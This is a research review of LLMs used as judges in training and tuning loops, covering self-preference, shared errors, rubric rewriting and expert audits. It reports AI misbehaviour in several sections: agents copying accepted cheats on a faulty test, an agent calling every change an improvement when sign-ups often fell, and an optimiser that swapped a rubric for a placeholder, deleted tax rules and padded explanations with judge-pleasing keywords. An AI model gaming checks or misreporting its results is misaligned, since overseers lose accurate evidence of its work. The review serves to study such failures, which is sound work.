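Early evidence of self-preference came from news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise articles from two collections. They asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, each to recognise its own summaries. The versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

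But a strong model may prefer its own summary because that summary is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked for correctness. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others.

Most of the self-preference in strong models was justified. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. Both figures are possible because the model was seldom wrong. In a tuning loop, the judge needs to catch those rare wrong answers.

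Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this comparison overstates self-preference, because a model that gets a question wrong is probably also poor at judging other models' answers to it. When a Qwen model, for example, had answered a problem wrongly and a rival had answered it correctly, they recorded how strongly Qwen voted for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and had Qwen vote again. They counted only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

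Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded this baseline. On the news summaries, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own by 18 to 23 percentage points. Some large models kept a clear bias. For example, on factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' by 23 points. Chen and colleagues had reported that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but with the new baseline it helped only inconsistently.

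In a tuning loop, a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the judge favoured its style or couldn't solve the problem. But if judges reward wrong answers mostly because they can't solve the problems, hiding who wrote the answer will do little good. A model that grades its own work, as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 do, is likely to be weak at judging answers to the questions it gets wrong.

### Labels, style and related models

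*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 and then scored all the sets. Several models scored their own sets much higher than the other sets, but in some cases the other judges also scored those sets highly. No self-preference remained after the analysis adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly every set similar scores.

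Judges scored a set about 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt credited it to "another language model". The effect was about the same whichever model had actually chosen the set, so a loop that tells the judge it is reviewing its own work may inflate the scores.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did find self-preference in the judging of written medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%.

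Familiar wording could explain why the two studies disagree, since the medical answers carried each model's style and the story elements did not. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers used four families of open models (each a line of related models from one developer) and collected 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own outputs, so any favouritism had to be towards a related model.

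Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family by comparing the support that the same answers received from related and unrelated judges. Qwen answers received 62% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the others. Answers from Yi, the weakest family, received 50% from the Yi judge and 42% from the others. Looking only at how strongly each judge favoured its own family would have hidden the Yi judge's bias. It would also have been misleading for Qwen, whose answers were the best in the test and were favoured by other judges too.

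Across the four model families, judges gave answers from their own family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, which persisted when the analysis included human verdicts on quality. The judges also assigned the words in those answers about twice the probability they assigned to words in answers from other families. Accounting for this difference in probability reduced the advantage by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the advantage. Answer order was a more basic problem, because swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

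In a tuning loop, a fixed bonus for every answer from a related generator has the same effect as any other constant leniency. It can also mislead a team that uses the scores to choose between generators from different companies. A bonus for familiar wording is more worrying because it varies from answer to answer, so training could push the generator towards wording that is predictable to the judge. Awuni and colleagues did not train a generator, so this remains a prediction.

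The judge may also be related to the model that wrote the generator's training data, a problem researchers call preference leakage. If a team trains a chatbot on dialogues written by an LLM and then uses the same LLM as the judge, the training has already moved the chatbot's style towards the judge's. High scores could then partly reflect that resemblance.

A judge can overrate a system that has too much in common with it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge called Umbrela to reorder the results of search systems from a public competition. Human assessors agreed that the results had improved, but when Umbrela also did the scoring, its scores were far too high. It scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while the human assessments put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the humans disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more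 than twice the rate for the original systems.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

The fully shared errors in the crop example are an extreme case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how close real models come to it by comparing several hundred LLMs' answers to multiple-choice questions. The paper measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

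| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for how often models agree on wrong answers, because a good multiple-choice question includes a wrong option that tempts many people too. But a judge that picks the same wrong option as the generator will accept the wrong answer, whatever made it tempting. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

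Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of better models, because this kind of judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer differs. A generator that becomes more accurate than its judge can therefore lose reward for correct answers.

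Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a judge's verdicts on free-text answers are affected when it makes similar mistakes to the model it is judging. Like Cohen's kappa, their similarity measure corrects for chance agreement. They define this as the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies, so two models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

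Nine judges marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the reference answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, where it got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

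This pattern also held for models from different families, but it is a correlation. Goel and colleagues point out that proving the cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse. In a separate comparison of 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

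Nearly all models make some of the same mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on some of these they all chose the same wrong option. A few of those questions may have faulty answer keys, but for the rest, no judge from that group would have caught the mistake.

Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Law is a specialist field, where a missing or misremembered rule is harder for non-experts to spot.

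### When the judge relies on the generator's account

An evaluator can repeat a generator's mistake without already holding the same false belief, if it accepts the generator's claims without checking them. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* with an agent that edited a website to increase sign-ups. In each round, the agent changed the landing page, the marketing text or the sign-up steps, and an evaluator decided whether to keep the change.

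A program simulated users and counted their sign-ups. The count depended on whether the page had a clear sign-up button, how large the page was, how many steps users had to complete and how long the text was. Park and Choi ran the simulator on a separate network and checked that the agent could not reach it.

They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first kept a change if the agent had edited the files and reported why the change would help. The second used a stronger LLM as a judge, which read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. It was told to reject changes by default and warned that attractive additions could make the page too heavy. The third kept a change only if the simulated sign-ups had risen. Each method had three runs of six rounds, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

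| What decided | Changes kept per run | Kept changes with no gain or a loss | Sign-ups, peak → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 6.0 of 6 | 56% | 95.0 → 76.7 |
| The stronger judge | 3.0 of 6 | 44% | 100.0 → 86.7 |
| The simulated sign-ups | 2.7 of 6 | 0% | 113.0 → 113.0 |

The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. A report that is always positive gives an evaluator no information. In one run that relied on these reports, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds as the agent removed unnecessary steps and wrote a clearer page. The agent then added customer praise and an email box, which it also said would help, but sign-ups fell to 91.

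The stronger judge made mistakes in both directions. Of the 18 changes it reviewed, 10 brought no gain, and it accepted 4 of those (40%), all of which reduced sign-ups. It rejected 3 of the 8 real improvements (37.5%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 38%). The four bad changes were therefore 44% of the nine it kept, as shown in the table. The judge accepted real improvements at a slightly higher rate than the other changes, but with so few changes, the difference could easily be luck.

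The evaluator gave sensible-sounding reasons for accepting a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change, but sign-ups fell by 23. It had all the files, so it wasn't relying only on the agent's account, but nothing in them showed how users would respond.

Park and Choi checked this explanation with a second task, where success was visible on the website itself. The page needed a form, an email field and a submit button, with exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge accepted every productive change and no unproductive ones. When changes were accepted based on the agent's own report, half of them still achieved nothing, because nobody checked the report against the page.

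This was a pilot with one agent model, three runs per method and simulated users. The last method's 0% is true by definition, because it rejected every change that did not raise sign-ups. Park and Choi also wrote the simulator's rules and hid them from the judge, so the size of the judge's error depends on those rules. They reply that experts often misjudge which changes will help on real websites too, which is why companies run controlled tests.

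The simulated sign-ups were also only a proxy. In one case, the judge rejected the removal of an email verification step because it would bring in unverified users. The simulator counted this as a wrongly rejected improvement, but a business might well have agreed with the judge. Even so, given the contrast between the two tasks, a team can usefully ask before handing over the judging whether an expert would need to see a laboratory result or a harvest to know if the advice worked. If so, a stronger LLM reading the same report will not remove that need.

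### How an accepted mistake spreads

In Park and Choi's loop, each wrong verdict affected one website. If agents share a memory, an accepted output can also become an example for the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most running on the same OpenAI model.

The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Their instructions were not to write code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, and to report the problem if they could not finish honestly. In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked any code that passed the visible tests as accepted, including code that cheated.

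Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In one of the team experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The acceptance label had its own effect, since the share of agents who cheated fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The example also showed agents a method that worked, which may explain why so many copied it even after the reversal.

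An LLM reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat copied it anyway. A low false acceptance rate therefore isn't enough to prevent copying if other agents can still read the rejected outputs. Vaid did not test whether deleting them would help.

A warning from an honest agent worked much better if the cheat was not already marked as accepted in the record. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

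Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% in the comparison group. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of them cheated on the next problem.

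Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so agents don't always copy the cheats they see. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. No model's weights changed, so the results are most relevant to loops that improve agents through memory, prompts or stored examples. FRAGMENTA's surrogate chemist worked this way, and a doubtful rule in its notes on the nuclear receptor carried over into later runs. If a loop updates the weights, accepted cheats could also enter the training data, but Vaid leaves open whether that would have a lasting effect.

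### What a second model family can and cannot fix

Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution against self-preference. It removes the advantage that Awuni and colleagues measured for related models and ensures that the judge and generator don't share the same weights. Dietz and colleagues recommend excluding any judge related to the system under test, but warn that some bias may remain because different companies train on overlapping text.

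A second model family can also bring different knowledge. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more when the two models in a pair made different mistakes, even after accounting for the gap in accuracy. The smaller models labelled data rather than judging outputs, but a tuning loop would probably also benefit if the agent and the generator made different mistakes.

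Choosing a judge from a different company than the generator only partly reduces shared mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to how often two models gave the same wrong answer, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong. A team would learn more by measuring how often a proposed judge repeats its generator's known errors than by checking who made the judge.

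Adding more judges has the same limitation. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that several LLM judges shared a subtler bias. Their ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings did not. Agreement among LLM judges can therefore make a model's self-description look accurate when people would not confirm it.

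Adding a judge from a second model family also can't provide evidence that none of the judges has seen. The judge in Park and Choi's experiment was a separate and stronger model, and it still could not tell which changes would increase sign-ups.

Disagreement between models is still useful for choosing which questions an expert should review. The majority was wrong on about 16 of every 100 Colombian law questions, and at least one model had the right answer on about 14 of those 16. It was impossible to tell from the votes alone which model to trust, but a lawyer who reviewed every question with a dissenting answer would find most of the majority's mistakes. The lawyer would miss some of the questions that every model got wrong, and might have to read many that the majority got right.

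## What goes wrong when the agent also rewrites the objective?

A bad rule in the objective does more damage than a wrong verdict, because it applies to every answer in every later round. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, since they are all based on the same rule. Rewriting the objective also makes progress hard to measure. If a chatbot scored 0.6 under last week's rubric and scores 0.8 under this week's, the answers may have improved, the rubric may have become easier, or both.

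### A score that rises because the rubric changed

Suppose an agronomist writes a ten-point rubric to grade a chatbot that advises on crop diseases. It gives four points for naming the disease, three for the right dose of treatment and three for stating how long to wait before harvest. In round 1, 90% of answers name the disease, 70% give the right dose and 20% state the waiting period. Dividing the points earned by the points available, as *Autorubric* does, gives an average score of 0.63.

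An agent then replaces the waiting-period criterion with "is polite", which every answer already satisfies and which is also worth three points. In round 2, only 10% of answers mention the waiting period, and nothing else has changed. The loop reports a score of 0.87.

| | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 answers | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Round 2 answers | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The loop reports only the 0.63 and the final 0.87, because it scores each round under the rubric in use at the time. To get the other two figures, a team has to keep the answers from every round and score them under every version of the rubric. The score falls slightly or stays the same down each column, where the rubric is fixed, so the chatbot has not improved. Changing the rubric alone raises the score of the answers in the first row by 0.24.

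Re-scoring separates the two causes, but only an agronomist can decide which rubric is better. Re-scoring can also reveal progress that the reported score doesn't show. In *AMARIS*, the agent that updates the rubric is instructed to "raise the bar" once rewards are high and outputs have become generic. A flat score may then mean the answers are improving as fast as the rubric gets harder.

Scores can become incomparable even if nobody edits the text. In Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, training also changes the model that does the judging, so the same criterion may produce a different verdict a month later. Shan and Shao propose measuring this with a frozen set of answers:

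drift(c, t) = 1 − corr(sₜ, s₀)

Here s₀ is the set of scores the answers received on criterion c at the start, and sₜ is the set they receive after t rounds of training. If the judge still ranks the answers the same way, the correlation is 1 and the drift is 0.

Shan and Shao have not yet tested the measure, and it misses two kinds of failure. If a judge becomes equally lenient towards every answer, the correlation stays perfect, so a team should also compare the average scores. The measure also can't detect a generator that has learned to satisfy a criterion's wording while ignoring its purpose, because the frozen answers predate that behaviour.

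### Eureka and the fixed task metric

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), one of the first systems in which an LLM rewrote an objective, avoided the problem of changing scales by scoring results with a fixed task metric. It used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots, which engineers usually do by trial and error. GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The system trained a robot with each one and measured, for example, whether the robot completed the task. GPT-4 then received the best candidate and a summary of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. After five rounds, the best rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

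GPT-4 could rewrite the reward but not the task metric, so every version of the reward had a score on the same scale. A reward that gave robots easy points for useless movements would have produced robots that failed the task, and the search would have dropped that reward.

The fixed metric was still incomplete. Ma and colleagues asked 20 people to compare videos of two running humanoid robots. One was trained with Eureka's best automatic reward, and the other with a reward revised after a person watched the robot run and described what to correct. A large majority preferred the second robot, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait, qualities the metric did not measure.

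Success in expert work can rarely be measured this quickly. A simulated robot finishes its task in seconds, but a farmer only finds out at harvest whether the advice was good. Later systems for expert work therefore use an LLM both to judge the outputs and to rewrite the criteria, without an independent measure of success.

### From intent to written criterion to executable rule

To train a model on what an expert wants, someone first writes it down as a criterion, and then a program or an LLM judge applies that criterion to outputs. Either step can depart from what the expert wants.

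*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) illustrates the first step with a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points if the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility earns the same nine points as one that stays on topic. A chemist would have preferred the shorter answer, but the rubric had no criterion for that preference.

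They also derive a limit on how much such gaps can misdirect training:

‖g − g′‖ ≤ G × (total weight of the missing criteria)

In this formula, g is the training update that the expert's full list of criteria would produce, g′ is the update that the written rubric produces, and G depends on the model but not on the rubric. The less weight the missing criteria carry, the closer training stays to what the expert wants, which is a good argument for filling gaps in a rubric. But the proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight, so the limit doesn't apply when an agent adds a bad criterion.

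In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed the second step going wrong. They watched nine industry practitioners use their tool, EvalGen, to evaluate an LLM that extracted the names of people, brands and other entities from tweets. GPT-4 turned each written criterion into several candidate checks, either Python code or a prompt for an LLM judge, and EvalGen chose the check that best matched the user's own grades.

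All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but meant different things by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the LLM to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to include Nike without the symbol. Both received the same code, which searched the output for the "#" character. This worked for the second participant but not the first, who could not fix it by grading more outputs because every candidate check contained the same misunderstanding. The same step, turning a criterion into code, introduced the error in FRAGMENTA's bonus for spiro centres, which also rewarded ordinary fused rings.

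An LLM judge can also overlook part of a criterion. In their study of medical and science rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 verdicts in which the judge used for training said an answer met a criterion and all three stronger LLMs said it didn't. GPT-5.4 sorted these verdicts by cause and found that in 33% of them, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. The stronger of the two training judges made about a seventh as many errors as the weaker one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same. An agent that writes criteria could avoid many of these errors by putting only one requirement in each criterion.

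### Rubrics that change during training

There are good reasons to change a rubric during training. Once every answer satisfies a criterion, that criterion no longer helps distinguish good answers from better ones. Training can also produce unforeseen flaws, such as answers that include praise for their own relevance.

Rezaei and colleagues had an LLM add criteria to a human-written rubric during training. For each question, the LLM compared eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version, and turned the differences into about eight new criteria. Rezaei and colleagues measured progress on separate questions, using human-written rubrics without the added criteria. On expert science questions, the model scored 33.6 before training, 39.2 after training on the human-written rubrics alone and 41.5 after training with the added criteria.

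The gain from the additions is modest, and an LLM applied the test rubrics. But those rubrics never changed, so an easier objective can't explain the improvement. The same experiments also support keeping the human rubrics, since models trained on them did better on seven of nine measures than models trained on rubrics an LLM wrote from scratch.

*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that criteria an agent writes in response to outputs always lag behind the model, since the agent can only react to what the model has already done. Training may reward a new flaw until the agent notices it. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a different weakness, in the context of research agents, for rubrics that an LLM writes from memory. These rubrics can only test for what the LLM already knows, but a good research report may contain facts the LLM has never seen.

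*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the rubric writer alongside the generator. It rewarded the rubric writer for criteria that gave different answers different scores, covered a range of topics, resembled a reference rubric and helped the generator revise its answers. The reference rubric determined whether a revision counted as an improvement.

Another version removed the reference rubric, so a revision only had to score better under the new rubric. That reward doesn't measure whether the criteria are right. A criterion such as "Uses numbered steps" would do well if only some answers had numbered steps, because the generator could easily add them when revising. The table shows results for a model with four billion parameters. HealthBench and RaR-Medicine test medical answers, and the other two benchmarks test general conversation and following instructions.

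| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Warm-up on example answers | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Warm-up, then fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| Warm-up, then changing rubrics with a reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| Warm-up, then changing rubrics without a reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

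Without the reference, the model did almost as well on HealthBench, which supplied the training questions, but fell below the original model on the other three benchmarks. Rewriting the rubrics doesn't fully explain these losses, because most of the drop on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench had already happened in the warm-up, and training on fixed rubrics did about as badly. The only version that avoided serious losses let the rubrics change and kept a reference. Each version ran only once, but the results are better evidence for keeping a reference than for banning changes to the rubrics.

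Ding and colleagues warn that a generator and rubric writer built from the same model may reinforce each other's biases, and that the criteria may become too narrow. They also tested Rezaei and colleagues' method on models that had already been through the warm-up. It lowered the four-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 23.8 to 8.0 but raised an eight-billion-parameter model's from 34.3 to 37.7. The method's benefit evidently depends on the model, or on set-up details that the two teams handled differently.

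Criteria also tend to become more concrete during training. In *EvoLM* (2026), the share of criteria that were only a general label fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, while the share that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one example Shan and Shao cite, "Ensure mathematical accuracy" was replaced by a criterion that the answer is 144.

A small judge can check whether an answer matches a given value, such as 144, much more reliably than it can assess whether the answer is accurate. But if the rubric writer has miscalculated that value, the judge will reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, and the rubric no longer requires it to solve the problem. Someone reading the rubric may also miss the error, because a precise criterion looks more trustworthy than a vague one.

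In mathematics, a team can check new criteria against known answers. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards a criterion when meeting it correlates with a correct final answer. Without an answer key, another LLM often has to choose between rubrics. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses an LLM this way and acknowledges that it may misjudge answers whose quality it can't verify, such as complex code.

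Still, rewriting can bring a rubric closer to what people want. In *SkillCoach* (2026), rewritten rubrics covered 83.7% of the key steps that people had marked in 50 test cases, up from 71.6% for the original rubrics. An LLM from outside the rewriting process judged the coverage, and its judgment is weaker evidence than a human count. Coverage also wouldn't reveal a harmful extra criterion, because it measures only what a rubric leaves out.

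### Failures in a working system

Most of these studies report average scores, which reveal little about individual edits. Vansh Wahi, an AI research engineer, describes several bad edits in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report from September 2026. For several months, Wahi ran loops in which an LLM optimiser rewrote prompts to raise a score. Nine of the ten test suites covered legal and commercial documents, and the tenth covered code quality. The optimiser edited the judge's instructions in the code-quality loop and the working agent's prompt in the document loops. A compliance agent's prompt contains the rules it enforces, so editing the prompt can also change what counts as a violation.

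In an early version of the code-quality loop, a judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and the optimiser tried to bring its ratings closer to those of human reviewers. The judge's ratings differed from the reviewers' by 0.96 points on average. The optimiser then replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no ratings, and the software that read its replies silently filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The average error fell to 0.92, so the loop selected the placeholder as the best version. A person found the mistake during an audit.

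A judge that always answers 3 can have a lower average error than one that reads the code, because most human ratings lie near the middle of the scale. Suppose reviewers give three codebases 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The lenient judge is off by 1.33 points on average, while a constant 3 is off by only 0.67, even though it can't distinguish the best codebase from the worst. A rank correlation would have exposed the problem, because identical scores don't rank the codebases.

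Another failure began with a bug in the software that converted reviewers' feedback into reference labels. If a certain piece of text was missing from a record, the software labelled the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required but was labelled compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct report as an error and removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In a loop that only scored the agent, the bad label would have lowered the agent's score by one point, but this loop also rewrote the rules, so the agent lost its instructions for checking tax clauses in every later contract.

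In a third case, the optimiser found by itself a weakness in the judge, which compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. A single combined score would have looked like progress, whereas a team that scores detection and explanation separately might notice that only the explanation score rose.

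This is one author's account of internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. Wahi used a single family of models, measured most results once, and cautions against inferring how common each failure is. The incidents are still informative because each involves a specific edit whose effect is easy to follow.

### Six attempts to fix the judge's rubric

Wahi tried to fix a bad judge by improving its instructions over six rounds in the code-quality suite, which had reference ratings for 54 directories of code.

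| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

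Four rounds of better-written rules did not raise agreement. The only gain came in round 6, which kept the rubric's wording but made the judge write its rationale before its score. An LLM produces text in order, so a score written first can't draw on the rationale that follows. Wahi suggests that the judge had been choosing a score and then writing reasons to justify it.

This result rests on a small sample. Of the 54 directories, round 6 produced three more exact matches than round 1 and five more than round 5. Repeating an unchanged test usually moved Wahi's results by no more than one case, so the improvement may well be real, but it needs testing on other models. A team can try putting the rationale first with almost no effort.

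The reference ratings are a more serious weakness. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories, and a model that Wahi had tuned to match those engineers rated the other 39. The table therefore mostly measures how well one LLM agrees with another.

One version of the judge's prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set. Wahi attributes the difference to overfitting, which is likely because a prompt can fit 15 examples by accident. But engineers rated only 15 of the directories, and a model rated the other 39. If the engineers' 15 were the tuning set, the judge matched 12 of the 15 human ratings and only 16 of the model's 39, so errors in the model's ratings could explain some of the gap. Either way, the 80% was a poor guide to how the judge would perform on new code.

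### When experts change their own criteria

The simplest protection against bad edits would be to freeze the expert's criteria before training, but experts also revise their criteria, often for good reasons.

Shankar and colleagues saw this repeatedly in their study of tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two participants at first failed any output with even one extracted entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

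Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they doubt that it would stop with more time, because the criteria depend partly on which outputs people see. They compare it to teachers who revise a marking scheme after reading some of the essays and then re-mark the earlier ones. Few people would object to revising the scheme as long as the teacher applies the new version to every essay.

The same check can help distinguish learning from unwanted drift in a tuning loop. A team scores its stored outputs under the old and new criteria. An expert then judges the outputs whose verdict changed, without knowing which version produced which verdict. Suppose a new rubric reverses the verdict on 30 of 100 crop-advice answers. If the agronomist agrees with the new verdict on 26 of them, the change probably captured something the old rubric missed. If the agronomist agrees with the old verdict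 on 26, the rubric has moved away from what the agronomist wants.

This works less well when the expert has changed too. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that an occasional common noun does no harm, or they may have got used to a model that kept making the mistake. They would endorse the relaxed rule either way, so their agreement doesn't show which happened. Asking a colleague who hasn't seen the outputs would help, as would checking whether the occasional common noun causes problems for whoever uses the list.

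To judge a change to the criteria, Wahi suggests asking whether the rule would still be correct if a team replaced every case in the test set. A limit on contract length passes if it comes from a professional standard, but not if an optimiser inferred it from three failed cases that happened to exceed it. The text of a rule may not reveal its source, so an agent that edits criteria should record where each one came from.

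An agent that relies on an expert's old feedback can't learn this way. The expert would have changed the criteria after seeing the new outputs, but the agent has only the expert's comments on earlier ones. It can spot that two new answers differ, as the LLM in Rezaei and colleagues' method does, and write a criterion about the difference. It is harder for the agent to tell whether the difference matters. If one answer recommends a fungicide that stopped working in the region last year, an agronomist who has visited the fields will object, while an agent with two-year-old notes may prefer that answer because the expert praised the product in them.

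Old feedback can also include grades that the expert never fully believed. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues twice graded an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, though they didn't think it was bad. Several others went back and changed their grades. An agent that learns from the first set of grades would treat them all as the expert's real opinion and could turn them into rules.

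## How can agent feedback be audited against experts while the loop runs?

An expert who no longer scores every output can still audit the agent by scoring a sample without its help. The team then compares the expert's verdicts with the agent's to estimate how good the outputs are and how often the agent is wrong about them. Each audit needs a new sample of current outputs, because training changes what the generator writes and earlier labels may describe outputs it no longer produces.

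### What the expert should review

The sizes below are only an example. At five minutes per output, the 145 outputs would take an expert about 12 hours.

| Part of the audit | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs from the current round | 100 | Estimate quality and the judge's error rates |
| Targeted outputs | 30 | Find new kinds of mistake |
| Repeats from earlier audits | 15 | Measure the expert's consistency |
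| Changes to the objective | All | Catch bad rules before training on them |

The random sample should come from everything the generator produced, including outputs that the judge rejected. An expert who sees only accepted outputs can find the bad ones, but can't tell how many good outputs the judge discards. The expert also can't calculate the false acceptance rate, which is the share of all bad outputs that the judge accepts, because some bad outputs are among the rejections.

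The targeted sample covers outputs where mistakes are most likely or most harmful. It should include outputs on which two judges disagree, outputs with flaws that an exposure audit has identified, and high-scoring outputs, because training makes them more common. These outputs must stay out of the quality estimate. If 50 of the 100 random outputs are good but only 5 of the 30 targeted ones are, pooling them gives 42% good outputs instead of 50%.

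Some outputs the expert has already judged go back to the expert unmarked, mixed in with the new ones. An expert who reverses 3 of 15 earlier verdicts will also sometimes disagree with a perfect judge. If all the reversals are from fail to pass, the expert has probably become more lenient.

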